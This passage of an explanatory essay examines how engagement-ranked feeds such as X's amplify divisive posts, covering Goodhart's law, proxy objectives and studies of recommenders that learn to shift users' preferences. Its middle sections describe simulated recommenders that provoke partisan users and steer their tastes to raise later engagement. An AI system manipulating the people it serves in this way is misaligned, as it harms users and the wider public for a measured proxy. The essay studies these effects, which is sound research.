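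This question makes little difference in EU law, because a feed's explicit objective is enough to meet the definition of AI, and the ban on manipulation also covers effects.

Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, would have rejected the distinction between purpose and effect. He held that the purpose of a system is what it does, and saw no point in claiming that its purpose is something it constantly fails to do. This principle is useful when a company responds to evidence about its feed by quoting its mission statement. Taken literally, however, it makes every effect a purpose, even effects nobody wants, such as the sore arms that vaccination campaigns reliably cause.

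Treating a system's effects as its purpose, as Beer's dictum does, also discards information that anyone trying to fix a feed would need. Changing the formula may be enough if division is only a by-product of it, and the company's staff may welcome the change. If the company wanted division, a better formula would not help for long, because the company would look for another way to produce it. The dictum is more convincing as advice to judge a system by its effects before its owner's description of it.

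### The argument in five premises

The argument that engagement ranking favors divisive posts without anyone intending it has five premises:

1. The software orders posts by a score that rises with the predicted probability of certain actions, including replies.
2. Posts hostile to another social or political group draw more of these actions than comparable posts do, especially the actions that contribute most to the score.
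3. The model predicts this difference reasonably well.
4. Penalties for actions such as "not interested" do not cancel the advantage.
5. No term in the score stands for division, so a post loses nothing by increasing it.

If all five are true, the software will rank hostile posts higher than it would if those actions did not count, even if nobody chose this result. This does not imply that most of a feed is hostile, or that seeing hostile posts changes anyone's opinions.

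X's published formula establishes the first premise for X. The fifth premise needs care, because the neural network may well have learned to recognize hostility as a way to predict replies. Even if it has, hostility affects the score only through the predicted actions, and mostly by raising it. X also filters posts separately from scoring them. For example, if X labels a post as an insult aimed at a person, it keeps the post out of the For You feeds of people who don't follow the author. But a politely worded post that encourages one half of a country to despise the other half would pass such a filter.

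### A worked example

The following example uses X's weights from August 2026 and invented probabilities. One post is a pleasant remark the user agrees with, and the other is a jab at the user's political side.

| Action | Weight | Probability, agreeable post | Contribution | Probability, provoking post | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 12% | 0.0600 | 4% | 0.0200 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.4% | 0.0200 | 2% | 0.1000 |
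| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.02% | −0.0086 | 0.05% | −0.0216 |
| **Score** | | | **0.0714** | | **0.0984** |

The provoking post ranks first only because the user is more likely to reply to it. The user is three times as likely to like the agreeable post and less than half as likely to dismiss it. If the reply weight were below about 3.3, the agreeable post would rank first.

The order would also flip if the chance of a "not interested" on the provoking post rose above about 0.11%. That is roughly six more users in 10,000, so the fourth premise depends on small differences in a rare action. The December 2026 weights for likes and "not interested" bring the two scores closer together. If the reply weight is still 5, the scores become 0.094 and 0.100, and the order flips when the chance of a "not interested" on the provoking post exceeds about 0.06%.

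The result also depends on the user. Someone half as likely to reply to either post would see the agreeable one first, because it would score 0.061 and the provoking one 0.048. A user who often argues and one who never does can therefore get the same two posts in opposite orders. At the original reply rates, if the provoking post came from a stranger, X's 25% discount would cut its score to 0.074, still narrowly ahead of the agreeable post.

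The weights partly allow for how rare an action is, as JOPR points out, so the high reply weight does not by itself prove that X set out to encourage arguments. A post's reach also depends on repeated interaction between users and the ranking, so a score that is 38% higher does not mean 38% more readers. The Knight First Amendment Institute made this point about the extra score that Twitter gave paying subscribers in 2023.

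### Whether hostile posts draw more engagement

Researchers have tested the second premise, which is about people, in several ways. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) analyzed 2,730,215 posts on Facebook and Twitter by US news outlets and members of Congress. They counted words that referred to the other political side, such as the names of its politicians or labels like "leftist" and "right-wing". They compared these counts with the number of shares, adjusting for factors such as the account's follower count and whether the post included a picture or a link.

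On average, each word about the other side in a post was associated with 67% more sharing. The figure was 41% for news outlets and 99% for members of Congress. Each negative emotional word was associated with only 14% more, and words about the author's own side made no reliable difference. On Facebook, each word about the other side was also associated with about twice as many "angry" reactions, and such words strongly predicted comments. Facebook had by then changed its ranking to favour comments and reactions.

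These results support the premise only in part. Rathje and colleagues measured mentions of the other side, which need not be hostile. One of the most shared posts in their liberal sample announced that President Trump had been impeached. The study is correlational, and its data come from the United States, mostly in the years before the 2020 election. The number of shares also depends on how many people saw a post, which the platforms' ranking had already influenced, so a large total may not mean that readers were eager to share it. To address the weakness of correlational data, Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025) used 43,932 headlines in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* and found that negative wording and references to group identity each add to the effect of the other.

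A field experiment gives stronger evidence of cause and effect, though for a broader kind of content. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people in July 2022, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension. The extension only recorded activity for the first two weeks. For the next six, it hid toxic posts, comments and replies on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen 391 participants, without telling them. A language model scored each text, and the extension hid anything above 0.3, meaning that about three in ten human raters would call it toxic. (A summary that one of the researchers wrote for ProMarket gives the threshold as 0.2.)

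The extension hid 7% of the texts, which lowered the average toxicity of what participants saw by 73%. An index of engagement across the three platforms fell by a small but measurable 0.054 standard deviations. People spent 9% less time on Facebook, or 1.3 minutes a day, and saw 27% fewer advertisements there. Their own posts and comments also became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter.

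Hiding any 7% of a feed might reduce engagement, and the experiment did not test this by having the extension hide harmless posts at random for a comparison group. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues answer that the mix of topics hardly changed, and that an earlier experiment on Facebook altered people's feeds without reducing the time they spent on the site. In their separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, participants who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points, or 18%, more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing for it. A shortened feed cannot explain that result. However, "toxic" covers swearing and personal rudeness as well as hostility between groups.

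Neither study isolates replies, which have a large weight in X's formula. A study in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues comes closer. They asked 715 American users of X about their personal values in the fall of 2024, collected their feeds and compared the values in the posts with the users' own. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), replies were 6.8% of interactions, but they went disproportionately to posts that clashed with the user's values. In Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Bernstein says that platforms misread angry engagement as a desire for more of the same. The study was observational, and a clash of values is not always hostile.

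The most direct evidence for the whole argument comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. Responding to the study in August 2026, he wrote that "the reply predictor" had been the largest contributor to ragebait (posts designed to provoke angry replies), and that the company knew angry replies were causing people to see more such posts. This is one executive's brief statement, but it describes the mechanism in the argument, and he had no obvious reason to invent it.

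### Goodhart's law

This is an example of a more general problem with proxies. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *CHASE* (2026), a paper on how ranking reshapes the content people produce, describes the law in terms of optimization, where pressure on a proxy weakens its connection with the goal it stands for.

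David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways a measure can diverge from the goal it stands for, and a feed that ranks by replies can show all of them. Replies partly reflect things other than a post's value, such as how annoying it is, and the posts with the most replies are likely to rank high on those things too. The link between replies and value can also hold in the normal range, where three replies often mean a conversation, but fail at the extremes, where three thousand may mean a fight. Satisfied users may reply more because they are satisfied, in which case provoking more replies will not make them happier. Lastly, authors who work out what the ranking favours will write posts to suit it. Researchers have long studied the same behaviour among publishers who alter their pages to rise in search results.

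These four mechanisms explain why a proxy fails, but not why an engagement score would favour anger in particular. Lerman (2026) proposes in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that quick emotional reactions are easier for a model to predict than considered judgments, because they are more frequent and vary less from person to person. A system that optimizes predicted behavior will therefore rely on them heavily. Lerman calls this functional misalignment, in which the system performs as designed but the signals it optimizes diverge from what people value. Her paper synthesizes earlier research and does not test the proposal with new data.

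### A model of people who scroll for longer than they want

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show mathematically how a platform could harm its users while trying to please them. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest wishes someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably be right to refill it.

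In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a considered self. After each item, the impulsive self carries on automatically with probability p, which the researchers call the "moreishness" of the content. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay. It gains an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and q is the probability, after each item, that it still wants more. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The averages for one session are:

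items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the time when the considered self is enjoying the session. The second covers the time after the considered self has had enough but the impulsive self keeps scrolling. The considered self also decides whether to open the app, and doesn't open it if the expected net benefit is negative.

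With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, increasing only the moreishness gives these results:

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

Engagement rises while the benefit falls, until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting that maximizes engagement leaves the user with no net benefit. If the platform had instead made the content interesting for longer, by raising q to 0.95 with p at zero, users would have viewed 20 items and gained a benefit of 20. A platform that measures only session length would rate that feed almost the same as one that gives users a benefit of 1.

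In the model, engagement and benefit can rise together for a while before they diverge if more tempting content is also more valuable, so not all engagement is suspect. The model concerns only the user's own welfare and does not mention politics. It applies to divisive posts if they are more like chips than salad. That is plausible for an insult that someone feels compelled to answer, but this needs separate evidence.

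### Objectives that leave something out

Division mostly harms people other than the user who is scrolling, so a model of that user's welfare will miss much of the damage. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when an objective omits something its designers value. One of its examples is a recommender system whose designer values the sum of four quantities: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four quantities can add up to no more than 100. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the proxy objective includes only revenue and engagement quality.

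Suppose a chronological feed starts with scores of 1 each for revenue and engagement quality and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. As the system raises revenue and engagement quality, the two measured quantities, evenly, the total climbs to 20, when all four equal 5, and then falls. At the end, revenue and engagement quality are about 7.1 each, diversity and well-being are zero, and the total is 14.1, less than at the start. Staff who watched only the proxy would have seen it rise throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

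The theorem behind the example shows that optimizing any incomplete proxy for long enough pushes the total value below any given level, if two conditions hold. First, no change can continue forever while remaining both possible and worthwhile. (In mathematical terms, the set of feasible states at least as good as any given level must be compact.) Second, at least one omitted quantity must be able to fall far enough. In the example, if a rule kept diversity and well-being from dropping below 3, the final total would be about 18.8, which is better than the start.

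A real feed only partly meets the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes that a system optimizes one fixed proxy indefinitely, whereas X has changed its weights repeatedly and its software can only choose among posts that people have written. It also assumes that the measured and omitted quantities compete for the same limited resource. A theorem cannot establish whether more replies come at the expense of community well-being, which depends on the facts. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* therefore shows that a feed can do harm just because its objective is incomplete, but not that any particular feed does.

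The degree of optimization also matters. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the result among work on limiting optimization to reduce the risks of a misspecified objective. In the example, moderate optimization of the proxy was beneficial.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two remedies work within their model. The system can hold the omitted quantities constant, though this is hard in practice because designers may not know all of them. Or people can replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the things that currently matter most to them. This works if the system does not waste resources and does not change the world faster than people can respond.

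### Whether engagement is simply what users want

A defender of engagement ranking can deny that engagement differs from what users want. Economists often infer preferences from choices because people can say they want something without having to act on it. People may tell a survey that they want civil debate because it is the respectable answer, whereas they give up time to scroll. On this view, a company that ranks posts by what users say they want, instead of what they choose, is being paternalistic. The toxic-content experiment gives this view some support. Participants with cleaner feeds spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing.

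Different kinds of behavior can suggest different preferences, however. In their survey experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that toxic posts made participants more likely to open the comments. They also asked participants how much money they would want for a later task that involved reading similar posts. Participants seemed to want more for reading a hateful post than for a comparable neutral one, though this evidence is only suggestive, and swearing without hatred made no difference to the price. The result gives some reason to think that people's clicks can conflict with the choices they make when they have time to think, such as naming a price. A platform that records only clicks cannot detect that conflict.

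Studies also find that engagement-ranked feeds differ from the feeds people say they want. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose the values they wanted their feeds to reflect, and ranking posts by those values produced an order uncorrelated with that of their engagement-ranked feeds. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) clearly distinguished posts that tend to draw engagement from posts that an ideal feed should put first. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, an audit of Twitter's ranking, found almost no earlier studies of whether ranked feeds satisfy stated preferences better than a chronological or random feed.

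X does not treat every reaction as a sign of what users want either, since it gives some reactions negative weights. Even if engagement measured each user's wishes perfectly, it would leave out everyone else's. Some people may, after careful thought, want a feed that mocks the other party. The people it mocks have an interest too, but the score for that feed contains only predictions about the person reading it.

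### How X has tried to correct its score

X changed how it treated replies several times in 2026. On 13 July, Bier announced that people would see more posts from mutuals, according to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026). He said that without this change the reply section had felt like a "battleground" full of strangers. According to 404 Media, he told critics in August that X no longer favored replies as it once had, and claimed that a "15x boost" to the reply predictor for friends' posts had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. According to JOPR, the August code still favored replies over likes, and its boost for friends' posts multiplies the reply weight by four, not 15.

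In the worked example, the boost would raise the agreeable post's score to 0.131 if a friend had written it, well above the 0.074 for a stranger's jab. But a friend's jab would score 0.398. The boost therefore moves attention from strangers to friends, and reduces hostility only to the extent that friends are less hostile than strangers.

Despite appearing to be another correction, the December weights reduced the penalty for "not interested" relative to a like, from about 86 likes in August to about 79. X increased the penalty itself, but raised the weight of a like by a larger proportion.

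X's most ambitious correction targets posts that push people to reply, share or click. On 19 November it added labels for these posts but left them switched off. Since the early December release, the software has looked up the labels for the top 200 candidate posts while it builds a feed. X says that for posts with the reply label, "predicted replies are not counted" in the ranking, and the share and click labels work the same way. The public code lacks the final switch in the ranking step, so outsiders cannot confirm that labeled posts have already stopped getting credit for predicted replies, shares or clicks.

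If the provoking post in the example received this label, its score would fall from 0.0984 to −0.0016. X's code maps negative scores to a narrow band just above zero, below every post with a positive score, so the post would drop from first place to near the bottom. But the label is meant for posts that solicit replies. A sincere attack on the other party that doesn't ask for replies could keep all its credit, so the correction works better against authors who game the proxy than against hostility itself.

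Such corrections are proxies too, and they can penalise the wrong posts. X's separate labels for reply spam at first had no general exception for authors answering people who had replied to them, and X had to add one in December to protect ordinary conversation. The December code also contains an unused rule that would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if it drew more than seven reposts per 100 likes, or far more link clicks than usual. X calls this measure "negativity", but an appeal to find a missing child might well exceed the same limit.

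## Whether the system learns to change its users

In the examples so far, people's reactions are fixed. But over months, the people who read a feed and those who write for it both change, and the feed may be one of the causes.

Three processes could make a feed more hostile over time, and public debate often treats them as one. In selection, the software finds posts that fit reactions a person already has, so someone who enjoys arguing about immigration sees more arguments about immigration. In adaptation, the people who write posts notice what gets attention and produce more of it. In steering, the software shows posts that change a reader because the changed reader will be easier to engage later. Selection and adaptation need only a score that rewards certain reactions. Steering also needs some way for the software's influence on people to affect its choices. Steering is the most alarming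 of the three and the least supported by evidence.

### Russell's claim

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, made the best-known argument that recommendation algorithms steer their users in *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that the better way for an algorithm to maximize clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply present what the user likes. The algorithm can show predictable users posts that they will almost certainly click on. Russell added that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (2020) quotes this passage when discussing how platforms influence behavior. Russell listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

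According to *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), software has an incentive to steer a user only if the posts influence the user's opinions and the changed opinions affect the quantity the software maximizes. The second condition fails if the software counts only the reaction to the next post, because a lasting change in opinion would affect only later reactions. Russell's claim therefore depends on optimization over many interactions. In his book he mentions only maximizing clicks, but in a public discussion the same year he named reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, which can satisfy the second condition.

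### A two-step example

A one-step ranker picks the post with the highest expected engagement now. A long-run ranker maximizes a sum:

total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

r₁ is the engagement with the next post, r₂ is the engagement with the one after it, and so on. The number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much later engagement counts. If γ is 0, only engagement with the next post counts.

In a hypothetical example, a user has a 30% chance of opening a local news story and a 20% chance of opening a post that insults a rival party. Seeing the insult makes the user more partisan, which raises the chance of opening a similar post next time to 50%.

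| First post | Expected clicks now | Expected clicks on the best second post | Total (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local news | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Insult | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The one-step ranker shows local news both times. The long-run ranker gives up 0.1 clicks now to gain 0.2 later, so it shows the insult first whenever γ is above 0.5. The one-step ranker has no such incentive because each record in its training data pairs a post only with the reaction to that post, so the first post gets no credit for a click on the second.

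A one-step ranker can still change people. It would show the insult first to a user with a 35% chance of opening it, and that user might become more partisan too. That change would be a side effect that training had not rewarded. Training does reward the ranker for provoking immediate reactions.

*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* suggests removing the long-run incentive by rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the user's original opinions would predict. In the example, starting with the insult would then earn 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50, less than the 0.60 for local news. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, point out that if a user became interested in politics independently of the feed, the system would keep choosing posts to suit their old interests.

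### How testing can bring the incentive back

A company can reintroduce the incentive to change users without using reinforcement learning. Suppose it compares two one-step rankers, one of which happens to give insults a small boost that puts them first. In a test that counts only the first post, the boosted ranker loses, with 0.20 clicks to the other's 0.30. In a test that also counts the second post, it wins by 0.70 to 0.60, and the company keeps it. The longer test favors the ranker that changes users, even though neither ranker accounts for later clicks.

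*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes this cycle of training, retraining and tuning as an outer loop that might push systems designed for short-term goals toward long-term manipulation. Retraining alone only fits the model to users as they change. The pressure to change users comes from keeping the versions of the system that perform best over time.

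X's published formula scores each post by adding up predictions about that post, so its ranking optimizes one step at a time, although X's staff may choose the weights with longer tests. It is unclear how many other platforms optimize directly for the long run. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes reinforcement learning for recommendations as promising but largely experimental, and not yet in wide use. However, *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, 2023) reports that the Chinese video company Kuaishou had fully launched such a system in its main app by 2023. The system's objective is to shorten the time between a user's visits, which is the kind of long-run quantity that Russell's argument depends on.

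The gains from long-run methods vary widely. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that a later Kuaishou test on 20% of users raised watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%, which the company regards as highly significant at its scale. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) describes a one-week test in twelve markets in which the long-run method mostly chose different shows from those the existing method chose. Fewer people tried the recommended show, but a measure of listening over 60 days rose by 81%. A system can raise long-run engagement by recommending shows that people keep enjoying, so the rise is not by itself evidence of steering.

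### What the simulations found

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies algorithms that change their own future data. Such changes can be welcome, as when a working collision alarm reduces the number of collisions it has to predict. The paper examines when an algorithm would exploit its influence on that data even though its designers had set it to consider only the present.

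One of the researchers' tests is a game in which a program plays each round against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round, while cooperating earns a full point more in the next. A program that maximizes only its current reward should therefore always defect, and ordinary training usually produced that result. The researchers then trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large groups often learned to cooperate, even though each copy was still trained only on immediate reward. Even without this replacement, a common learning method called Q-learning kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. This apparently happened because the program's current move tended to match its last one, so cooperating coincided with the higher rewards produced by cooperating in the previous round.

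Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service. Showing an article increased a user's interest in similar articles, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. With the outer loop, the recommender became accurate sooner, and users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. The effect appeared only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. Moving the programs between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, largely fixed the problem in the game but not in the news service. The researchers had built the influence on users into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that an outer loop can increase such influence.

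Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated political steering. They say a system exploits user tampering if it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced in an imaginary world where recommendations cannot alter preferences. Their recommender made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, choosing among a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a post from either of the other sources. Seeing a post from the opposing side made partisans more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a 75% chance.

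The recommender, trained by Q-learning, tested left-leaning users with left-wing and centrist posts for about a quarter of the session. It spent the next quarter showing them mainly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on, then switched to left-wing posts for the second half. It did the reverse with right-leaning users and did not provoke centrists. A rough calculation shows how this could produce more clicks. Thirty left-wing posts, each with a 40% chance of a click, would produce 12 clicks from the strong-left user. If the right-wing posts raised that chance to the full 75%, the three phases could produce about 3, 0.75 and 11.25 clicks, a total of 15.

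The same strategy appeared with types of user that the recommender had never met in training. However, a crude alternative earned similar rewards by recommending at random for the first third of the session and then sticking with the most successful source. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training settled on tampering even though a safer policy was available. It also means that tampering brought little extra engagement. (The crude policy may have owed some of its success to random posts that provoked users by accident.)

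Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared a one-step and a long-run recommender on simulated users whose tastes drift toward whatever they expect to see. They measured how engaging the chosen items were according to the tastes users ended up with under that recommender, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if shown random items. They call the change in tastes under random items "natural". They also trained a third recommender whose objective included all three scores.

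| Recommender | Score by current tastes | Score by original tastes | Score by "natural" tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, all three scores in its objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender produced the most engagement, but with items that users would not have valued at all before their tastes shifted. It drove most users toward similar tastes. The one-step recommender had the same effect to a lesser degree, which confirms that a system can shift people's tastes without any incentive to do so. Adding the other two scores largely prevented the shift but reduced the long-run recommender's engagement by about 30%.

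These figures depend on the design of the simulation. Carroll and colleagues made users' choices less random in certain regions, so the recommender had something to gain by moving people there. In effect, they built in Russell's premise that extreme users are more predictable. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum asks *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* people's preferences, and doubts that the gain is large enough to matter in practice. Changing people is hard, so noise and the easier gains from showing them what they already like could swamp any benefit. Introducing someone to a video channel they go on to follow also makes them more predictable, but it gives them new information and doesn't necessarily change what they want.

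### Tests on real users

Experiments with real users have tested parts of this argument. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a large short-video platform's campaign of videos in which celebrities urged people to go to bed. For randomly chosen users, the platform raised the videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. Their late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week and their overall use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the boost ended.

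Luo and colleagues attribute the result to the system discovering preferences that users already had. In their account, the system had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos, so it had shown them few and collected little evidence of its mistake. The campaign supplied that evidence, and later feeds contained more related videos. Results differed with users' earlier exposure, which supports this explanation over simple persuasion or novelty. Still, a taste created by the campaign would leave a similar record of clicks. The experiment shows that a temporary change can retrain a feed in a direction its owner did not want, without any planning by the software.

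*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) uses a large experiment with randomized feeds to study the sharing of toxic posts. Its model separates changes in what people choose to share from the effect of using the platform less. Among users inclined to share toxic posts, changes in what they choose to share still account for the drop in toxic sharing when 60% of the feed is random. When at least 80% is random, the drop is large and comes mainly from lower engagement. What a feed shows can therefore influence what people share, but this does not establish that the ranking algorithm had learned to influence them.

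Evidence over longer periods is weaker. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) used Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 to measure how hard it was for users to move away from their existing preferences. Among users whose preferences did change, this became harder over time. The study excludes users whose preferences did not change and has no comparison group without recommendations, so it cannot show whether the algorithm was responsible. None of these studies shows a recommender in actual use choosing posts because of how they will change the reader.

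### Whether this would be manipulation

Carroll and colleagues' 2023 paper examines four possible features of manipulation: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its reward in training. X's ranker has an incentive to provoke an immediate reply but, on its own, none to make someone permanently angrier. A system trained on return visits does have an incentive to change people lastingly, if it has enough power over them to do so.

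Carroll and colleagues use "intent" to mean that a system can be understood as planning how its behavior will affect its objective. They don't claim that it has a mind. One test is whether the system would adapt if its actions influenced people differently. With its settings held fixed, X's ranker would order the same predictions in the same way whether or not the posts had lasting effects, so it shows no intent to cause those effects. A recommender that optimizes for long-run results might adapt, but outsiders would need access to the trained system to find out.

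Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Most users know that a feed is personalized, but few could say which reactions it is built to produce in them. Publishing the code helps only people who can read it. Carroll and colleagues call influence persuasion when the person understands and accepts it, and coercion when the person understands it but does not accept it.

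Harm is the hardest criterion to apply because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The alternative to a ranked feed could be a chronological feed, a random one, a competitor's or no social media, and some people would become more partisan under any of them. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users beforehand how much time they want to spend on a platform, and asking afterward whether they approve of how they have changed. Approval is imperfect evidence, since a system that changed someone's values might also change their opinion of the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of defining a good objective when an AI system can influence preferences. All eight either risk allowing unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical.

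If manipulation requires all four marks, X's published ranking does not qualify, because it lacks intent. If intent is not required, the answer depends mostly on harm. Carroll and colleagues do not settle on a definition. They note that a definition without intent would count accidents as manipulation, but that nobody agrees on how to measure intent.

### How posters learn what the feed rewards

People who post can adapt even if the software doesn't optimize for the long run, because they can look ahead for themselves. In *How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression in Online Social Networks* (2021), William Brady, Killian McLoughlin and colleagues used a trained classifier to detect outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Users who received more likes and shares than usual for outraged tweets went on to express more outrage. The daily effect was small: if outrage doubled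 a user's usual feedback, the researchers expected the user to express about 2–3% more outrage the next day. That could add up over months or among accounts with large audiences.

In two further experiments with 240 participants, Brady and colleagues controlled the feedback on a simulated Twitter, and participants learned to choose outraged posts when these earned more likes. This supports a causal interpretation of the findings from real tweets. On the real platform, people in ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage but responded less to feedback, perhaps because outrage was already a habit. The likes came from other users, so the study does not isolate the effect of ranking. A ranked feed reinforces this learning by showing posts that draw reactions to more people, who can then react too.

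Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), in *Ranking for Engagement*, model the loop between ranking and readers. In their model, an item's popularity is:

popularity = clicks + η × highlights

A highlight is a like or share, and η (eta) is the weight the platform gives it. One news item might have 100 clicks and 5 highlights, and a more extreme one 80 clicks and 20 highlights. With η at 1, the first item leads 105 to 100. With η at 2, the extreme item leads 120 to 110. Its higher position then brings it more clicks, which help keep it there.

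Germano and colleagues assume that people prefer to click on items that agree with them, and that people with extreme views are more likely to highlight what they read. Under these assumptions, a higher η increases engagement, but it also increases polarization and makes what people read less accurate. Personalized ranking increases polarization further. They propose a tax on highlights, which would give platforms a reason to lower η. But the supply of news items in their model is fixed, so it describes a feedback loop among readers but not how posters respond.

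*Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) models creators who do adapt. In the model, a recommender that always gives users the closest match to their opinions causes the creators' opinions to form clusters. Taking account of a wider circle of each user's social contacts reduces the clustering but leaves users somewhat less satisfied. Since satisfaction here means agreement, the model explains how creators could drift into separate camps but not why they would attack each other. The outrage that Brady and colleagues studied helps explain the attacks.

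### Why experiments on individual users miss this

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, describes ranking as a selection environment in which posters learn which messages spread, and the supply of messages available to everyone gradually changes. His article is a commentary without new data, but it identifies a limit of experiments that change the feeds of individual users.

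Suppose hostile posts make up 12% of the ranked feeds on a platform and 9% of the chronological ones. An experiment that moves a few thousand people to a chronological feed will find a difference of 3 percentage points. But the people they follow still write for the ranked feed, where nearly all their readers are. If the whole platform switched and hostility no longer brought posts more readers, the share might fall to 5%, and the full effect of ranking would be 7 points. The experiment misses the other 4 because both groups see posts from the same pool. It could also overstate the effect, since a chronological feed favors frequent posting and might fill up with hasty, angry posts if everyone used it.

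A platform could measure adaptation by changing the ranking for whole communities that have little contact with each other, or by randomly varying how much reach authors gain from hostile posts. Outsiders mostly have to compare people before and after a platform-wide change. Germano and colleagues did this with surveys from Italy and the United States around Facebook's 2018 decision to give more weight to shares and reactions. Afterward, people who relied on the internet for political information were more likely to report extreme positions than people who did not, and the gap between their feelings toward their own side and the other side grew more. This comparison can include the effects of adaptation, but it isn't randomized. Italy's general election in March 2018 may also have affected people who follow politics online differently from everyone else.

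## Whether engagement ranking shows people more divisive content

Three recent studies compared engagement-ranked feeds with chronological ones, two on Twitter (later X) and one on Bluesky. In all three, ranking showed people more contentious posts. They measured contentiousness differently, as hostility between political groups, moral outrage, or posts that clash with the reader's own values. The size of the increase also depends on which feed they used for comparison.

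### Choosing a baseline

Suppose 12% of the posts in someone's ranked feed are hostile. To tell whether ranking has amplified hostility, we have to compare that figure with a baseline, and different baselines give very different answers. The percentages below are invented.

| Baseline | Hostile posts in the baseline | Hostile posts in the ranked feed | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts from accounts the user follows | 9% | 12% | 33% |
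| Random sample of all posts on the platform | 6% | 12% | 100% |
| Posts the user says they want to see | 4% | 12% | 200% |

Someone who follows mostly angry accounts might have a chronological feed that is 15% hostile, and the same ranked feed would reduce that by a fifth, to 12%.

Comparing the ranked feed with posts from followed accounts shows what ranking adds to the user's own choices. Comparing it with all posts shows whether it distorts what people on the platform are saying, and comparing it with the posts a user asks for shows whether ranking serves what the user wants on reflection.

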